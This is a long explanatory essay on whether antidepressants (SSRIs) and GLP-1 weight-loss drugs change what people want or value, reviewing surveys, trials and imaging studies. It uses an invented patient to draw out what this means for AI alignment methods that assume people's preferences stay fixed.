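# How Medicines Change What People Want, One Approved Step at a Time, and What That Means for Aligning AI with Human Preferences

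## What would it mean for a medicine to change someone's values?

Many common medicines act on the parts of the brain that govern reward, craving, effort and fear. People take them to treat an illness or to lose weight, but the drugs may also change their motivation in other parts of life. The clearest candidates are selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), the most common antidepressants, and GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity. Psychiatrists study whether such drugs change what people enjoy and seek out, and philosophers ask when such a change counts as a change in values. The question also matters to AI researchers because many of them try to build systems that give people what they prefer, and those preferences may change.

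Ruth is an invented but ordinary case. At 38, after a divorce and a year of panic attacks, she starts an SSRI. It works, and she stays on it. Five years later her doctor warns her about her blood sugar and she adds a weekly GLP-1 injection, which also works. At 48 she is healthier and calmer than she has been in years. She has also left her choir, stopped cooking for twelve people on Sundays and let her membership of a tenants' campaign lapse. She walks long distances and spends more time with her mother. She regrets none of it, though she might not have chosen this life if someone had shown it to her at 38.

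The drugs may have caused these changes, or ten years and a divorce may have. If the drugs did, it is unclear whether her new concerns are hers in the way the old ones were. She agreed to panic less and to weigh less, but nobody asked her about the choir. Now suppose that an AI assistant has managed her calendar and charitable giving the whole time, with instructions to serve her preferences. It could keep booking the tenants' meetings, as she wanted when she set it up, or drop them because she now ignores them, and neither policy is obviously right.

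### Moods, tastes, preferences and values

People use the word "values" so loosely that almost any change could count as a change in them. A mood is a passing state that affects how everything seems, such as Ruth's gloom on a wet Sunday. A taste is a liking for a kind of experience, such as hers for dark chocolate. A preference is a disposition to choose or rank one thing over another. Other people can infer it from what she does or says, as when she picks choir practice over an evening at home. A value is a more lasting concern that she uses to judge her own preferences and choices. She believes landlords should treat tenants fairly, so she thinks a little less of herself when she skips a meeting about it to stay on the sofa.

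A person's preferences can change without their values changing, and vice versa. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their reasons and values. Ruth may start skipping choir because practice moved to a night when she is tired, but still care about singing as much as ever. She may also keep paying her campaign dues out of habit long after she has stopped caring about tenants.

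*1. Premise one* (Ammann, 2023), which argues that human values are malleable, describes several ways a person's values can change. A meat-eater who comes to think that animals matter morally replaces one value with another. Someone who values courage may come to value compassion as well. Someone who took honesty to mean not telling lies may refine it to cover misleading people with true statements. In each case the change shows up in how the person reasons and acts, and it could have gone differently. Ammann excludes behaviour under compulsion, such as what a person does at gunpoint. Some drug effects resemble the gunpoint case. For example, a patient may leave half her dinner because the injection makes her feel sick, even though she values the food as much as before.

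Ammann also considers an objection that matters for medicines, that perhaps only shallow values ever change and fundamental ones stay the same. If I want a yellow box because it holds chocolates, and I learn it is empty, I stop wanting the box but still want chocolate. Ruth's Sunday dinners could be like the box. If they were always a way of keeping friends close, and she now goes walking with the same friends, she has only changed her methods. If the friends themselves matter less to her, the change is deeper. Ammann replies that fundamental values may also change, but more slowly. That seems right, but an observer of Ruth's diary still couldn't tell whether she had changed her methods or cared less about her friends.

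A related objection is that what looks like a change in values is latent values unfolding. Ammann finds this weak as an explanation of how children's values change, since nobody can say in advance what a child's latent values are. The objection is stronger for antidepressants, because illness can suppress an interest the person clearly had. If Ruth sang for twenty years, stopped during a depression and started again on an SSRI, it is natural to describe her return to singing as recovery.

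### Wanting, liking and approving

Neuroscientists distinguish wanting a reward, which means being drawn to it, from liking it, which means enjoying it when it comes. The two can change separately, so a smoker can crave a cigarette that he will barely enjoy. Philosophers, following Harry Frankfurt, add that people have desires about their desires. The smoker has a first-order desire for the cigarette and perhaps a second-order desire to be rid of the craving.

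Endorsement is a person's approval, on reflection, of one of their own desires or of a change in them. It is the main reason to think drugs of this kind can be unobjectionable even when they plainly change preferences. Many people who take a GLP-1 drug to lose weight want, on reflection, to want less food, and a drug that reduces their appetite gives them that change.

But whether people endorse a change can depend on how it is described and when they are asked. Ruth endorsed being less hungry, but she never considered whether she would endorse being less drawn to company. In *Emotional Blunting During Antidepressant Treatment*, a review of patients' accounts and clinical studies, De las Cuevas (2026) notes that the same person may welcome muted emotions in a crisis and find them alienating once well.

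### The parts of a choice that a drug can alter

Several processes feed into even a small decision, and a drug may act on one of them and leave the others alone.

The most obvious thing a medicine could change is the felt reward, or how good the singing feels. If it shrinks, Ruth may go to choir less often but still think that music matters and be sorry that she enjoys it less. Her regret is then evidence that the value has survived. After enough years of this she might stop being sorry, and then it would be less clear that she still holds the value.

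Cues can also trigger craving before any reward arrives, as when the smell of a bakery draws someone in off the street. People on GLP-1 drugs report fewer nagging thoughts about food, or "food noise" (Bennett, 2026, *'We have no freaking clue' what weight-loss drugs are doing*). When someone loses a craving they already wished they didn't have, their values stay the same and become easier to act on. Losing the desire to work or see friends could be a change in the values themselves.

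A medicine could also change how much effort an activity seems to take, such as getting to rehearsal at seven on a winter evening. This would alter which values a person acts on without directly changing which ones she holds. Clinicians distinguish conditions that roughly match these differences. In De las Cuevas's account, anhedonia is a reduced capacity for pleasure, while apathy is reduced initiative in someone who may still have positive emotions. Emotional blunting, which some patients report on SSRIs, weakens both pleasant and unpleasant emotions. The conditions overlap, and a questionnaire that mixes them up will give misleading results about what a drug has done.

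Changing how someone learns from punishment has slower effects. This learning is how strongly a bad outcome, such as a quarrel, a loss or a public mistake, affects the next choice. A medicine that weakens it may help an anxious person finally answer her mail, but if the effect is too strong, she may repeat mistakes she used to learn from. Her values need not change on the day she takes the pill, but over ten years she will have learned to avoid different things.

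Aversion to harming others comes closest to being a value, since most people regard their refusal to hurt someone as part of their morality rather than a taste. Even so, the feeling of horror and the moral judgement can change separately. A surgeon gets over the horror of cutting into a body and cares no less about patients. If a drug made people more willing to harm others in an experiment, we would want to know whether they had become less squeamish or had stopped thinking that harm matters.

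If Ruth stops going to choir, her preferences have changed, but her values have changed only if she also stops thinking there was anything to miss, because she then judges by a different standard. Most experiments record people's choices and feelings, and very few record the standards they judge by, so findings about drugs usually provide only indirect evidence about values.

### The two drugs, and how many people take them

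Nerve cells release serotonin, a signalling chemical, and then take it back up. An SSRI slows the uptake, so more serotonin stays in the gaps between cells. Doctors prescribe SSRIs mainly for depression and anxiety, and researchers still dispute how the chemical change relieves either. GLP-1 drugs imitate a gut hormone that stimulates insulin and suppresses appetite. They attach to the hormone's receptors, and Taylor (2026) points out in *61 surprising ways weight-loss drugs can change your body* that these exist in many organs, including the brain. The best-known GLP-1 drugs are semaglutide (Ozempic, Wegovy), liraglutide (Saxenda) and tirzepatide (Mounjaro, Zepbound), which also acts on the receptor for a second gut hormone.

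*Antidepressant use among American adults in a 50-state survey* (Perlis, Ramachandiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that 16.6% of about 30,000 US adults surveyed in April and May 2025 said they were taking an antidepressant. The respondents came from an online panel, not a random sample, and were weighted to resemble the population. PhillyVoice's *Are too many Americans taking antidepressants?* (2026) gives the same figure of one in six. WBUR's *RFK Jr. is pushing to wean Americans off SSRIs* (2026) reports that nearly one in six take an SSRI specifically, which is probably a mix-up, because the matching survey figure covers all antidepressants. One in six can't be wildly off for antidepressants as a whole, because NCHS's *Mental Health Treatment Among Adults* (2026), based on a nationally representative household survey, found that 19.3% of adults took some medication for their mental health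 in 2024, which is a wider category.

In England, the agency that processes the health service's prescriptions identified 5.47 million patients who received an SSRI in 2024/25, or 61.6% of everyone on an antidepressant (NHSBSA, 2025). If the share were similar in the US, about one adult in ten there would be taking an SSRI, but this is a guess based on English prescribing. The English records also don't include the reason for a prescription, and doctors prescribe antidepressants for migraine and chronic pain as well as depression.

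Press figures for GLP-1 use in the US vary widely. Bennett cites an estimate of ten million people by the bank J.P. Morgan, and Taylor gives as many as one American in eight. The larger figure matches *Public Opinion on Prescription Drugs and Their Prices* (2026), by the health-policy organisation KFF, which found that 12% of adults were taking one of the drugs in March 2026, for any purpose, and that 18% had ever taken one. KFF also found 12% in November 2025. Its *Poll* release of May 2024 gave one adult in eight too, but that was the share who had ever taken the drugs, and only 6% were taking them at the time.

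Ten million users would be about 4% of adults, which looks like a figure from 2024. Gallup's *In U.S., GLP-1 Usage Reaches New High* (2026) puts current use for weight loss at 3% in 2024 and 11% in May and June 2026, after a revision in September. The official figure is lower and older than the polls. *Use of Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Medications and Modified Medication Use Among Adults* (Goodman, 2026) reports for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that about one adult in ten had used a GLP-1 drug in the year before July–August 2025. The best estimate for 2026 is about one in eight.

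None of these surveys includes the number of people who, like Ruth, take both. If the two habits were unrelated, about 2% of US adults, or some five million people, would do so.

### What an AI would be serving

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. An alignment target is what a given system is meant to serve, such as a person's current preferences, their considered values or a set of agreed rules. To make the target usable by a machine, engineers usually express it as a reward function, a formula that represents a person's preferences by giving each outcome a number.

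Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find this assumption in the common training methods. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the AI is then trained to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation trains the AI on the comparisons without a separate scoring model, but its mathematics still assumes that a reward function underlies them.

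Since people are inconsistent, these methods usually allow for noise. The standard choice model, which the field calls Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice *c* depend on its expected utility *U*:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

The parameter β sets how closely choices follow utility. At zero the person picks at random, and when β is large she picks the best option almost every time. Say choir is worth one unit more to Ruth than the sofa. With β at 2 she goes on 88% of evenings, and with β at 0.5 she goes on 62%. Only the product of β and the difference in utility affects the result, so a fall from 88% to 62% could equally mean that β is still 2 and choir's advantage over the sofa has shrunk to a quarter of a unit. We can't tell from her attendance alone whether her preference has weakened or her choices have become more random, and a drug might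 plausibly cause either.

The formula also doesn't include time, so *U* is the same function when Ruth is 38 and when she is 48. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list static preferences among the assumptions that reward-based alignment makes about a person, and say it is unclear what alignment with her means once her preferences change. An engineer could keep the system up to date by retraining it only on recent choices, but that would settle the dispute between the earlier Ruth and the later one in favour of the later, without anyone having argued for it. The problem gets harder if the AI's advice can influence whether she takes the drug.

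### Three tests for the evidence

How worrying this is depends on what the drugs do. Three tests help in reading the studies: cause, reach and persistence. A drug could pass all three and still have changed only someone's tastes, but if it fails the test of cause, there is no reason to attribute any change to it.

*Does the drug cause the change?* People start these medicines at unusual moments in their lives, and values also shift without drugs, through parenthood or ageing. Depression itself dulls pleasure, and De las Cuevas warns that clinicians can't always distinguish the effect of an antidepressant from remaining symptoms of the illness. Losing a lot of weight also changes a person's life. Trials that randomly assign people to the drug or a placebo account for most of these other influences. Trials in healthy volunteers rule out the illness as a cause, but their results are less informative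 about patients.

*Does it reach beyond the symptom treated?* A weight-loss drug is meant to make cake less tempting. If it also makes wine less tempting, its effect extends beyond what it was prescribed for, and if it made music less appealing, it would extend much further. This boundary is much harder to draw for depression than for appetite, because loss of interest in nearly everything is a symptom of depression, so almost any change in motivation could pass for part of the treatment or part of the disease.

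*Does it last after stopping?* An effect that fades with the drug is easier to reverse, and so easier to consent to. Many people stop for reasons unrelated to how the drug feels. Goodman cites research from 2022–2024 in which about half of the adults with overweight or obesity, but no diabetes, who started a GLP-1 drug gave it up over cost or insurance. People who stop for these reasons are useful for comparison, though losing insurance can also affect them in other ways. With antidepressants, withdrawal symptoms can make the first weeks after stopping hard to interpret. A change that would disappear on stopping may still matter a lot to someone who never stops, or who made a lasting decision while taking the drug, such as selling a piano.

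## What do SSRIs do to emotion and to the pull of reward?

Some people on an SSRI notice after a while that they no longer cry at sad films, and then that they no longer look forward to much. This is called emotional blunting. If Ruth's antidepressant contributed to her leaving the choir, blunting is the first cause to suspect.

Patients and doctors easily confuse emotional blunting with anhedonia, apathy, or depression that treatment has only partly relieved. Timing can help distinguish them. De las Cuevas notes that blunting often begins after a patient starts the drug or raises the dose, and may ease on a lower dose. Leftover depression persists despite treatment and may get worse if the dose falls, and anhedonia often predates treatment. Painful emotions are another clue, because people who are still depressed continue to feel low, while blunting dulls painful feelings too. People with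 apathy often don't mind it, whereas people with blunting are more likely to say they don't feel like themselves.

These clues don't always settle the matter, even for an expert patient. Adams (2025), a psychologist, has taken more than 23 antidepressants over 22 years. In *The Conundrum of Antidepressant-Induced Anhedonia*, he attributes his numbness to his current drug, moclobemide, which is not an SSRI. He finds the numbness less painful than depression and more like a sense of missing out, but he also describes how hard it is to know whether a flat spell is a side effect or the illness coming back. A doctor who mistakes blunting for lingering depression may raise the dose of the drug that is causing it.

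### How many people feel numb

In *Emotional blunting with antidepressant treatments* (2017), Goodwin, Price and colleagues surveyed 669 members of online consumer panels in Canada, the US and the UK who were taking a single antidepressant and were no more than mildly depressed. They asked to what extent these people were experiencing "emotional effects of your antidepressant", with examples that included feeling numbed and no longer caring about things that used to matter. Of the 669, 310 (46%) reported at least mild effects. Half of those 310 had been in treatment for seven years or more, and the group was about evenly split on whether the blunting was good or bad.

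Open online surveys give higher figures. Read, Cartwright and Gibson (2014), in *Adverse emotional and interpersonal effects reported by 1829 New Zealanders*, surveyed adults prescribed an antidepressant in the previous five years, and about 60% reported feeling emotionally numb. Read and Williams (2018), in *Adverse Effects of Antidepressants Reported by a Large International Cohort*, asked users in 38 countries which of 20 effects they had experienced from the drug. De las Cuevas reports that 71% of 953 respondents experienced numbness. The survey's abstract counts 1,431 respondents, so the 953 may be a subset. Fewer than 5% said anyone had told them about numbness when they got the prescription.

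Self-selection could account for some of the gap between 46% and 71%, because people who have had a notable experience are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. If 40% of all users were numb, and numb users were twice as likely to respond as the rest, the survey would show 57%. *Emotional side-effects of antidepressants reported*, a press release about the New Zealand survey published by Scoop, argues that the respondents were not hostile to the drugs, since 82% said the drugs had helped their depression. That is a good answer to the concern about hostility, but a grateful patient can also be numb, and more inclined to respond because of it.

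Recall bias is a separate problem. Someone who took a drug four years ago has to remember how she felt while taking it, before she started it, and before she was ill. If she has since come to blame the drug, she may remember the earlier periods as more vivid than they were. Questions that name the drug as the cause make this more likely.

However, asking about blunting without mentioning the drug doesn't reliably lower the figure. Kikuchi, Iga and colleagues (2024), in *A web‐based survey on the occurrence of emotional blunting*, asked 3,376 Japanese patients on antidepressants only whether they had had such experiences in the last six weeks, and 67% said yes. Unlike Goodwin and colleagues, they did not exclude people who were still badly depressed, which probably matters more than the wording. The figure also depends heavily on the measure. In a Thai clinic, Chadbunchachai, Vadhanavikkit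 and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of emotional blunting and its association with childhood adverse experiences*, found blunting in 56% of 106 patients with a single question and in 89% of the same patients with a questionnaire cut-off. "About half" is a fair summary for treated patients who are mostly well, but it counts people who feel numb while taking a drug, whether or not the drug is the cause.

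One questionnaire item comes closer to values than the rest. Christensen, Ren and Fagiolini (2022), in *Emotional blunting in patients with depression. Part I*, surveyed 752 people in Brazil, Canada and Spain whom they had selected for having emotional blunting. Two of the three worked for Lundbeck, which makes antidepressants. Of the respondents, 40% agreed that the drug seemed to make them "just not care about things that should matter to me", and the share was the same among patients in remission. A respondent who agrees still thinks that these things should matter, so she has kept the standard she judges by even though the feeling has faded. However, the questionnaire supplied the word "should", so it is limited evidence of what respondents thought. Someone who had stopped thinking that these things mattered might well disagree with the item, in which case the survey would not detect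 the change in her values.

### Depression flattens emotion too

Emotional blunting in patients on SSRIs may be a symptom of depression that the drug hasn't fully treated. The surveys give this considerable support. Goodwin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between blunting and depression scores, and Kikuchi and colleagues found one of 0.67. In the Thai clinic, 66% of patients who were still depressed reported blunting, compared with 45% of those in remission.

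Ivashchenko, Grass and colleagues (2026), in *Antidepressant-Induced Apathy in Adolescents with a Depressive Episode While Taking Sertraline*, followed patients aged 12 to 17 in a psychiatric hospital as they started sertraline, an SSRI. Among the 88 who completed eight weeks, the median blunting score fell from 65 to 38.5. The study had no placebo group, a third of the original patients dropped out, and some also took antipsychotics, so we can't attribute the whole fall to sertraline. Still, if SSRIs usually made depressed people more numb than they were before treatment, the scores should have risen.

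For many patients, treatment probably restores more feeling than it removes, and it may bring back concerns that the illness had suppressed. But the averages don't rule out that some patients are less numb than when they were ill and still more numb than before the illness.

Goodwin and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the blunting came from the drug by adding 150 people who had recovered from depression and had been off antidepressants for at least two months. Blunted patients with few remaining symptoms averaged 35 on the blunting questionnaire, against 26 in the recovered group. But only patients who had already reported blunting filled in the questionnaire, whereas everyone in the recovered group did, so the patients would probably have scored higher even if the drugs caused no blunting.

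Of the drugs compared, bupropion, which doesn't act on serotonin, had the lowest rate of blunting, at 33%. But only 40 people were taking it, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 48%.

A better test, which Goodwin and colleagues also describe, is to give antidepressants to healthy volunteers. If the volunteers felt no different, the illness would be the most likely cause.

### Giving an SSRI to people who are not ill

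Researchers in Copenhagen and Cambridge ran an experiment close to this one, but focused more on choices than on feelings. In *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023) gave identical-looking capsules to 66 healthy adults with an average age of 25. For 32 of them, the capsules contained escitalopram, a common SSRI, at 10 mg a day for three days and 20 mg a day after that. The other 34 took a placebo. A staff member with no other role in the study assigned people to groups matched for age, sex and IQ, which is why the researchers call the trial "semi-randomised". Everyone took the capsules for at least 21 days, and blood tests confirmed that the escitalopram group was taking the drug.

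The volunteers then did a long series of tests, two of which involved learning from rewards. In a reversal task, people choose repeatedly between options, learn from unreliable feedback which one is rewarded more often, and relearn when the better option changes. The escitalopram group made about as many errors as the placebo group. A difference appeared only when the researchers fitted a mathematical model to each person's sequence of choices. In that model, the escitalopram group had lower reinforcement sensitivity, meaning that differences in learned reward had less influence on their next choice. The difference between the groups was −2.77, with a 90% interval from −5.29 to −0.40. If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, the more usual 95% interval would reach about zero, so this result alone would be weak evidence.

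It has some support from the other task. In that task, each first choice usually leads to one second stage and occasionally to another, and then a reward may or may not follow. People tend to repeat a first choice that ended in a reward, and escitalopram weakened this tendency (a coefficient of −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.57 to −0.11). The difference in raw choices was modest. After a reward by the usual route, the placebo group repeated the choice 91% of the time and the escitalopram group 92%. After a reward by the rare route, the figures were 88% and 81%.

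The groups did not differ significantly on any other test measure after correction for multiple comparisons. These measures included memory, attention, gambling, reading emotions in faces, responses to unfair offers and moral judgement, where other researchers had reported effects from a single dose of a related drug. With about 30 people in each group, the study could have missed small effects. In the questionnaires, the escitalopram group reported more difficulty reaching orgasm, a known side effect of SSRIs.

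The blinding was imperfect. At the end of the study, 53% of the escitalopram group thought they had been on the drug, compared with 16% of the placebo group. People who expect a drug to make them feel flat could well report feeling flat. That expectation seems less likely to change how closely their choices follow rewards in a game, so imperfect blinding is a smaller concern here than it would be for a survey.

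This is much better evidence of causation than any count of patients who report feeling numb. The volunteers had no symptoms to relieve, so the effect also goes beyond what doctors prescribe SSRIs for. It is unclear how far the effect extends, because learning which option on a screen is rewarded is very different from deciding whether to keep singing. Langley and colleagues suggest that patients may experience lower reinforcement sensitivity as blunting, which is plausible but unproven.

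### What lower sensitivity does to a choice

In models of this kind a person keeps a running estimate of how good each option is. Let *d* be the difference between the estimates for two options. Leaving aside any habit of repeating the last choice, the probability of picking the better one is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-\beta d)}$$

where β is the reinforcement sensitivity. This is the Boltzmann rule from the discussion of reward functions, applied to two options whose values the person has learned from experience.

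If β started at an invented baseline of 8, a fall of about 2.8 would lower it to 5.2. The probability of choosing the better option would then change as follows.

| Difference in learned value (*d*) | β = 8 | β = 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 63% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 83% |
| 1 | almost 100% | 99% |

When the two options differ by 0.3, the drug takes the person from picking the worse one about one time in twelve to about one time in six. When one option is far better, the drug has almost no effect on the choice.

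The effect depends heavily on the baseline. Someone who started at 20 and fell to 17.2 would still choose the better option more than 99% of the time at the same *d*. The estimate is also uncertain. With a baseline of 8, the ends of the published interval would give probabilities of 91% and 69%, so the change in behaviour could be anywhere from hardly noticeable to large.

A fall in β also never reverses a ranking. The person still chooses what she preferred before more often than not, but less reliably. If this is what happened to Ruth, she would still prefer choir to the sofa, but she would miss more rehearsals, and other influences such as tiredness or habit would decide more of her evenings. Her preference would be weaker or noisier, but the equation has no term for her opinion of whether music matters.

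### Learning from losses

*Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram* (Langley, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports on a third learning task, which 64 volunteers from the same project did in a brain scanner. They chose between two abstract pictures at a time. In one pair, the better picture won money 70% of the time and the worse one 30%. In another, the worse picture lost money 70% of the time and the better one 30%. With a third, neutral pair, they neither won nor lost money.

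This time the difference was in how fast people learned. The usual way to model learning is to move the estimate *V* for the chosen option part of the way towards the outcome *r*:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The learning rate α is the fraction of the gap that one outcome closes. On the losing pair, escitalopram lowered the learning rate for punishment by 0.15, with a 90% interval from −0.31 to −0.01. If the rate fell from 0.40 to 0.25 (again, invented values) and a loss counted as −1, a person who started from zero would rate the picture at −0.78 after three losses in a row without the drug and −0.58 with it. On the drug, she would still learn to avoid the picture, but more slowly.

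Depressed people often overreact to negative feedback, so for patients slower learning from losses could be part of the cure.

The two papers report different effects. The 2023 analysis found lower reinforcement sensitivity and unchanged learning rates. In the scanner task, the punishment learning rate was lower, there was no sign of reduced sensitivity, and accuracy was about the same in both groups. Part of the discrepancy may be statistical, because choices depend on sensitivity (β) multiplied by the difference in learned values. With limited data, it can be hard to tell a person who learned slowly from one who learned well but whose choices follow that learning less consistently.

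Escitalopram reduced activity in the intraparietal sulcus, a region towards the back of the brain that helps to weigh uncertain rewards, when people saw the results of their choices on the winning pair. Oddly, the scans showed no significant difference in any region on the losing pair, even though that was where the learning rate differed. They also showed no difference in the nucleus accumbens, which neuroscientists usually associate with reward.

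Results from earlier experiments conflict even on the direction of the effect. Langley and colleagues cite one in which a week on an SSRI increased learning from punishment and reduced learning from reward, and another in which two weeks improved both. They suspect that the length of treatment explains some of the difference, since the brain takes weeks to adapt to the drug. Together, the findings suggest that SSRIs can alter how outcomes guide later choices in healthy people, but researchers don't yet know which part of the process changes.

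### Personality questionnaires

People in one large trial described themselves differently while taking an SSRI, as they might if the drug's effects were broad. *Personality change during depression treatment* (Tang and colleagues, 2009) randomly assigned 240 patients with moderate to severe depression to paroxetine (an SSRI), a placebo or cognitive therapy. It measured extraversion and neuroticism (the tendency to feel distress under stress).

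Depressed people tend to rate themselves as more neurotic, so any recovery can look like a change of personality. The placebo group helps to check for this. Its members' depression improved by 1.2 standard deviations, but their neuroticism fell by only 0.18. Compared with placebo patients whose depression had improved equally, patients on paroxetine reported 6.8 times as much change in neuroticism and 3.5 times as much in extraversion. These ratios are large partly because the placebo group's personality scores changed so little. Matching patients by how much they improved also loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because patients who get better on a placebo may differ from those who get better on a drug.

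Treatment increased patients' extraversion, which counts against the view that SSRIs make people withdraw. Low extraversion is a possible risk factor for depression. On this evidence, a depressed person who starts an SSRI becomes more likely to join social activities, and most patients would be glad to worry less.

Schalet, Tang and colleagues (2016), in *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms*, reanalyzed the same trial and found that the effect on neuroticism remained after they controlled for psychological symptoms such as guilt and low mood. This strengthens the analysis but isn't a replication, because the patients were the same.

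A separate placebo-controlled trial found much smaller effects in healthy people. Knorr, Vinberg and colleagues (2012), in *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits*, gave 10 mg of escitalopram or a placebo for four weeks to 80 people with a depressed parent or sibling. Neither neuroticism nor extraversion changed significantly. Agreeableness rose slightly on the drug, but the rise wasn't significant after correction for the number of traits tested. The dose was half that of the Copenhagen and Cambridge experiment, and on one of the two questionnaires neuroticism fell by about 0.4 standard deviations relative to placebo, which a trial of this size can't distinguish from chance. So the trial doesn't refute Tang and colleagues, particularly as healthy people have less distress to relieve. Knorr and colleagues also cite two small earlier trials in healthy volunteers,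 in which SSRIs made people more sociable and more self-directed.

In *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, depressed patients on escitalopram also became less neurotic and more open. But the comparison group received another active treatment, so recovery alone could explain these changes.

The evidence that SSRIs change personality is reasonable for depressed patients and weak for everyone else. Even in patients, a lower neuroticism score means that they feel distressed less often, and they might still want and admire the same things as before.

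### After a lower dose, a new drug or none

Doctors who recognise blunting usually reduce the dose or change the drug, and higher doses seem more likely to cause it, according to *Emotional Blunting in Patients With Major Depressive Disorder* (Ma, Cai and Wang, 2021). If the numbness lifts on a lower dose and the depression stays away, that is decent evidence about the individual patient, even without a placebo. The result of switching drugs is harder to predict. Bupropion is an obvious candidate because it does not act on serotonin, but the survey evidence for it comes only from those 40 people. De las Cuevas adds that some patients do best to continue their current treatment, and that others, who take the drug mainly to prevent a relapse, can reasonably plan to stop under supervision.

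In the survey by Christensen and colleagues, 39% of people with emotional blunting had considered stopping or had already stopped their antidepressant because of its emotional effects.

Researchers generally expect feeling to return after people stop taking the drug. Ivashchenko and colleagues, summarising earlier work, call blunting from antidepressants reversible, but direct evidence is harder to find. Langley and colleagues found no differences between the groups on questionnaires given one week after the test visit. But the volunteers had taken a reduced dose for five of those days, so they had been off the drug for only about two, and they did not repeat the learning tasks. De las Cuevas wants studies that follow patients for long enough to show whether blunting is stable, comes and goes or wears off.

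A minority of former users report sexual problems that continue after they stop taking SSRIs. De las Cuevas takes these reports seriously but describes both the frequency and the cause of the problems as uncertain. Depression and ageing can also cause sexual problems, and people whose problems clear up have little reason to report them, so the reports can't be used to estimate a rate. It is even less clear whether numbness can last in the same way. Current evidence doesn't show whether SSRIs pass or fail the test of persistence. Many patients take them for years, but the most careful experiment covers only 26 days of treatment.

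## What do GLP-1 drugs do to appetite, craving and motivation?

Ruth starts her weekly injection at 43 because she wants to eat less, and GLP-1 drugs reliably reduce appetite. Many users say they also drink or smoke less, and a smaller number say they have lost interest in exercise, hobbies or company. Randomised trials now support the claim about drinking, at least for some people, but the evidence for lost interest is still mostly personal accounts and a few case reports.

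### From the gut to the reward system

The gut releases GLP-1 after a meal, and the hormone slows the emptying of the stomach and helps people feel full. Some neurons in the brainstem also produce it. *Central nervous system effects of GLP-1 receptor agonists* (Brucar, Miller and Volkow, 2026), a review of 37 human imaging studies, describes how these neurons connect to GLP-1 receptors in the hypothalamus, which regulates hunger, and in reward areas such as the ventral tegmental area and the nucleus accumbens. Neurons in the ventral tegmental area release dopamine, a signalling chemical involved in wanting things, into the nucleus accumbens, so GLP-1 could plausibly affect craving.

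It is less clear that an injected drug takes this route, because a barrier keeps many molecules in the blood out of most of the brain. Brucar and colleagues describe a study that scanned people with obesity using a radioactive tracer designed to attach to GLP-1 receptors. The tracer attached around the pituitary gland, which lies outside the barrier, and nowhere else in the brain. The tracer probably never crossed the barrier, so the scan can't show whether semaglutide does. The drugs might instead act on the few brain areas the barrier doesn't protect, or on nerves from the gut, and affect the reward system indirectly.

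Experiments on animals suggested that GLP-1 drugs might reduce craving simply by dampening dopamine. In rodents, activating GLP-1 receptors reduces the dopamine released in response to cocaine, amphetamine or alcohol without changing the baseline level, according to *An interoceptive model of energy allostasis linking metabolic and mental health* (Mehrhof, Fleming and Nord, 2025). Exenatide, an older GLP-1 drug, weakened rodents' preference for sugar water over plain water. *GLP-1 receptor agonist exenatide uncouples food intake from hedonic and anticipatory regulation*, a study of monkeys, notes that researchers have interpreted this as anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure. Bennett describes an experiment on St Kitts in which the Copenhagen psychiatrist Anders Fink-Jensen gave vervet monkeys unlimited rum and found that those on semaglutide drank less than those on a placebo. If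 the drugs simply dampened dopamine, users should find nearly everything less rewarding.

But the results in people have been messier. Fink-Jensen told Bennett that his group thought they had worked out the mechanism until they tried it in humans. Exenatide reduced drinking in animals but failed in its first trial with patients. Even the animal results conflict. *Neurobiological Mechanisms and Therapeutic Potential of Glucagon-like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists*, a review of research on binge eating, describes an experiment in which animals given a higher dose of semaglutide collected fewer rewards but had more dopamine signalling when they collected one. This looks more like reduced wanting than an inability to enjoy them.

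### Waiting for chocolate milk

An imaging experiment found a similar split in people. Van Bloemendaal and colleagues (2015), in *Brain reward-system activation in response to anticipation and consumption of palatable food*, studied 48 people who were lean, had obesity, or had both obesity and type 2 diabetes. Each was scanned on three separate days, once with an infusion of exenatide, once with a placebo, and once with exenatide after a substance that blocks GLP-1 receptors. In the scanner, a cue signalled that chocolate milk was coming before it arrived through a tube, so the researchers could separate the brain's response to expecting the milk from its response to tasting it. They used a tasteless liquid for comparison.

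Participants with a higher body mass index (BMI) had a stronger response in the brain's reward areas when expecting the milk and a weaker response when tasting it. Exenatide weakened the response to expecting the milk and strengthened the response to tasting it, and people ate less. Blocking GLP-1 receptors largely prevented these effects, which is good evidence that exenatide produces them through those receptors.

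Cook (2026), in *Quieting "Food Noise"*, oversimplifies this by saying that the drugs make people want food less and like it more. When Brucar and colleagues separated the three groups, exenatide reduced anticipation in lean people and in people with both obesity and diabetes. People with obesity but no diabetes, who are typical candidates for a weight-loss prescription, responded more strongly to the taste of the milk but showed no significant change while waiting for it. A stronger brain response to milk also doesn't prove that someone enjoys it more.

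Results from longer studies are even less clear. In one, exenatide had no effect on anticipation after ten days, but the pattern of less anticipation and more response to eating appeared after 16 weeks. A study of liraglutide found changes at ten days that had disappeared by 12 weeks, and another found no difference from placebo at 16 weeks. Several of the studies that Brucar and colleagues reviewed had fewer than 15 people in each group, so some of this disagreement is probably due to chance.

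### Unwanted thoughts about food

Many patients say the drugs reduce "food noise". Cook, who works for the weight-loss company Noom, uses the term only for persistent thoughts about food that the person finds unwanted or distressing. He cites a 2025 questionnaire study in which adults with obesity who had more of these thoughts also tended to overeat. But he acknowledges that researchers need to measure food noise directly and test whether reducing it changes what people do.

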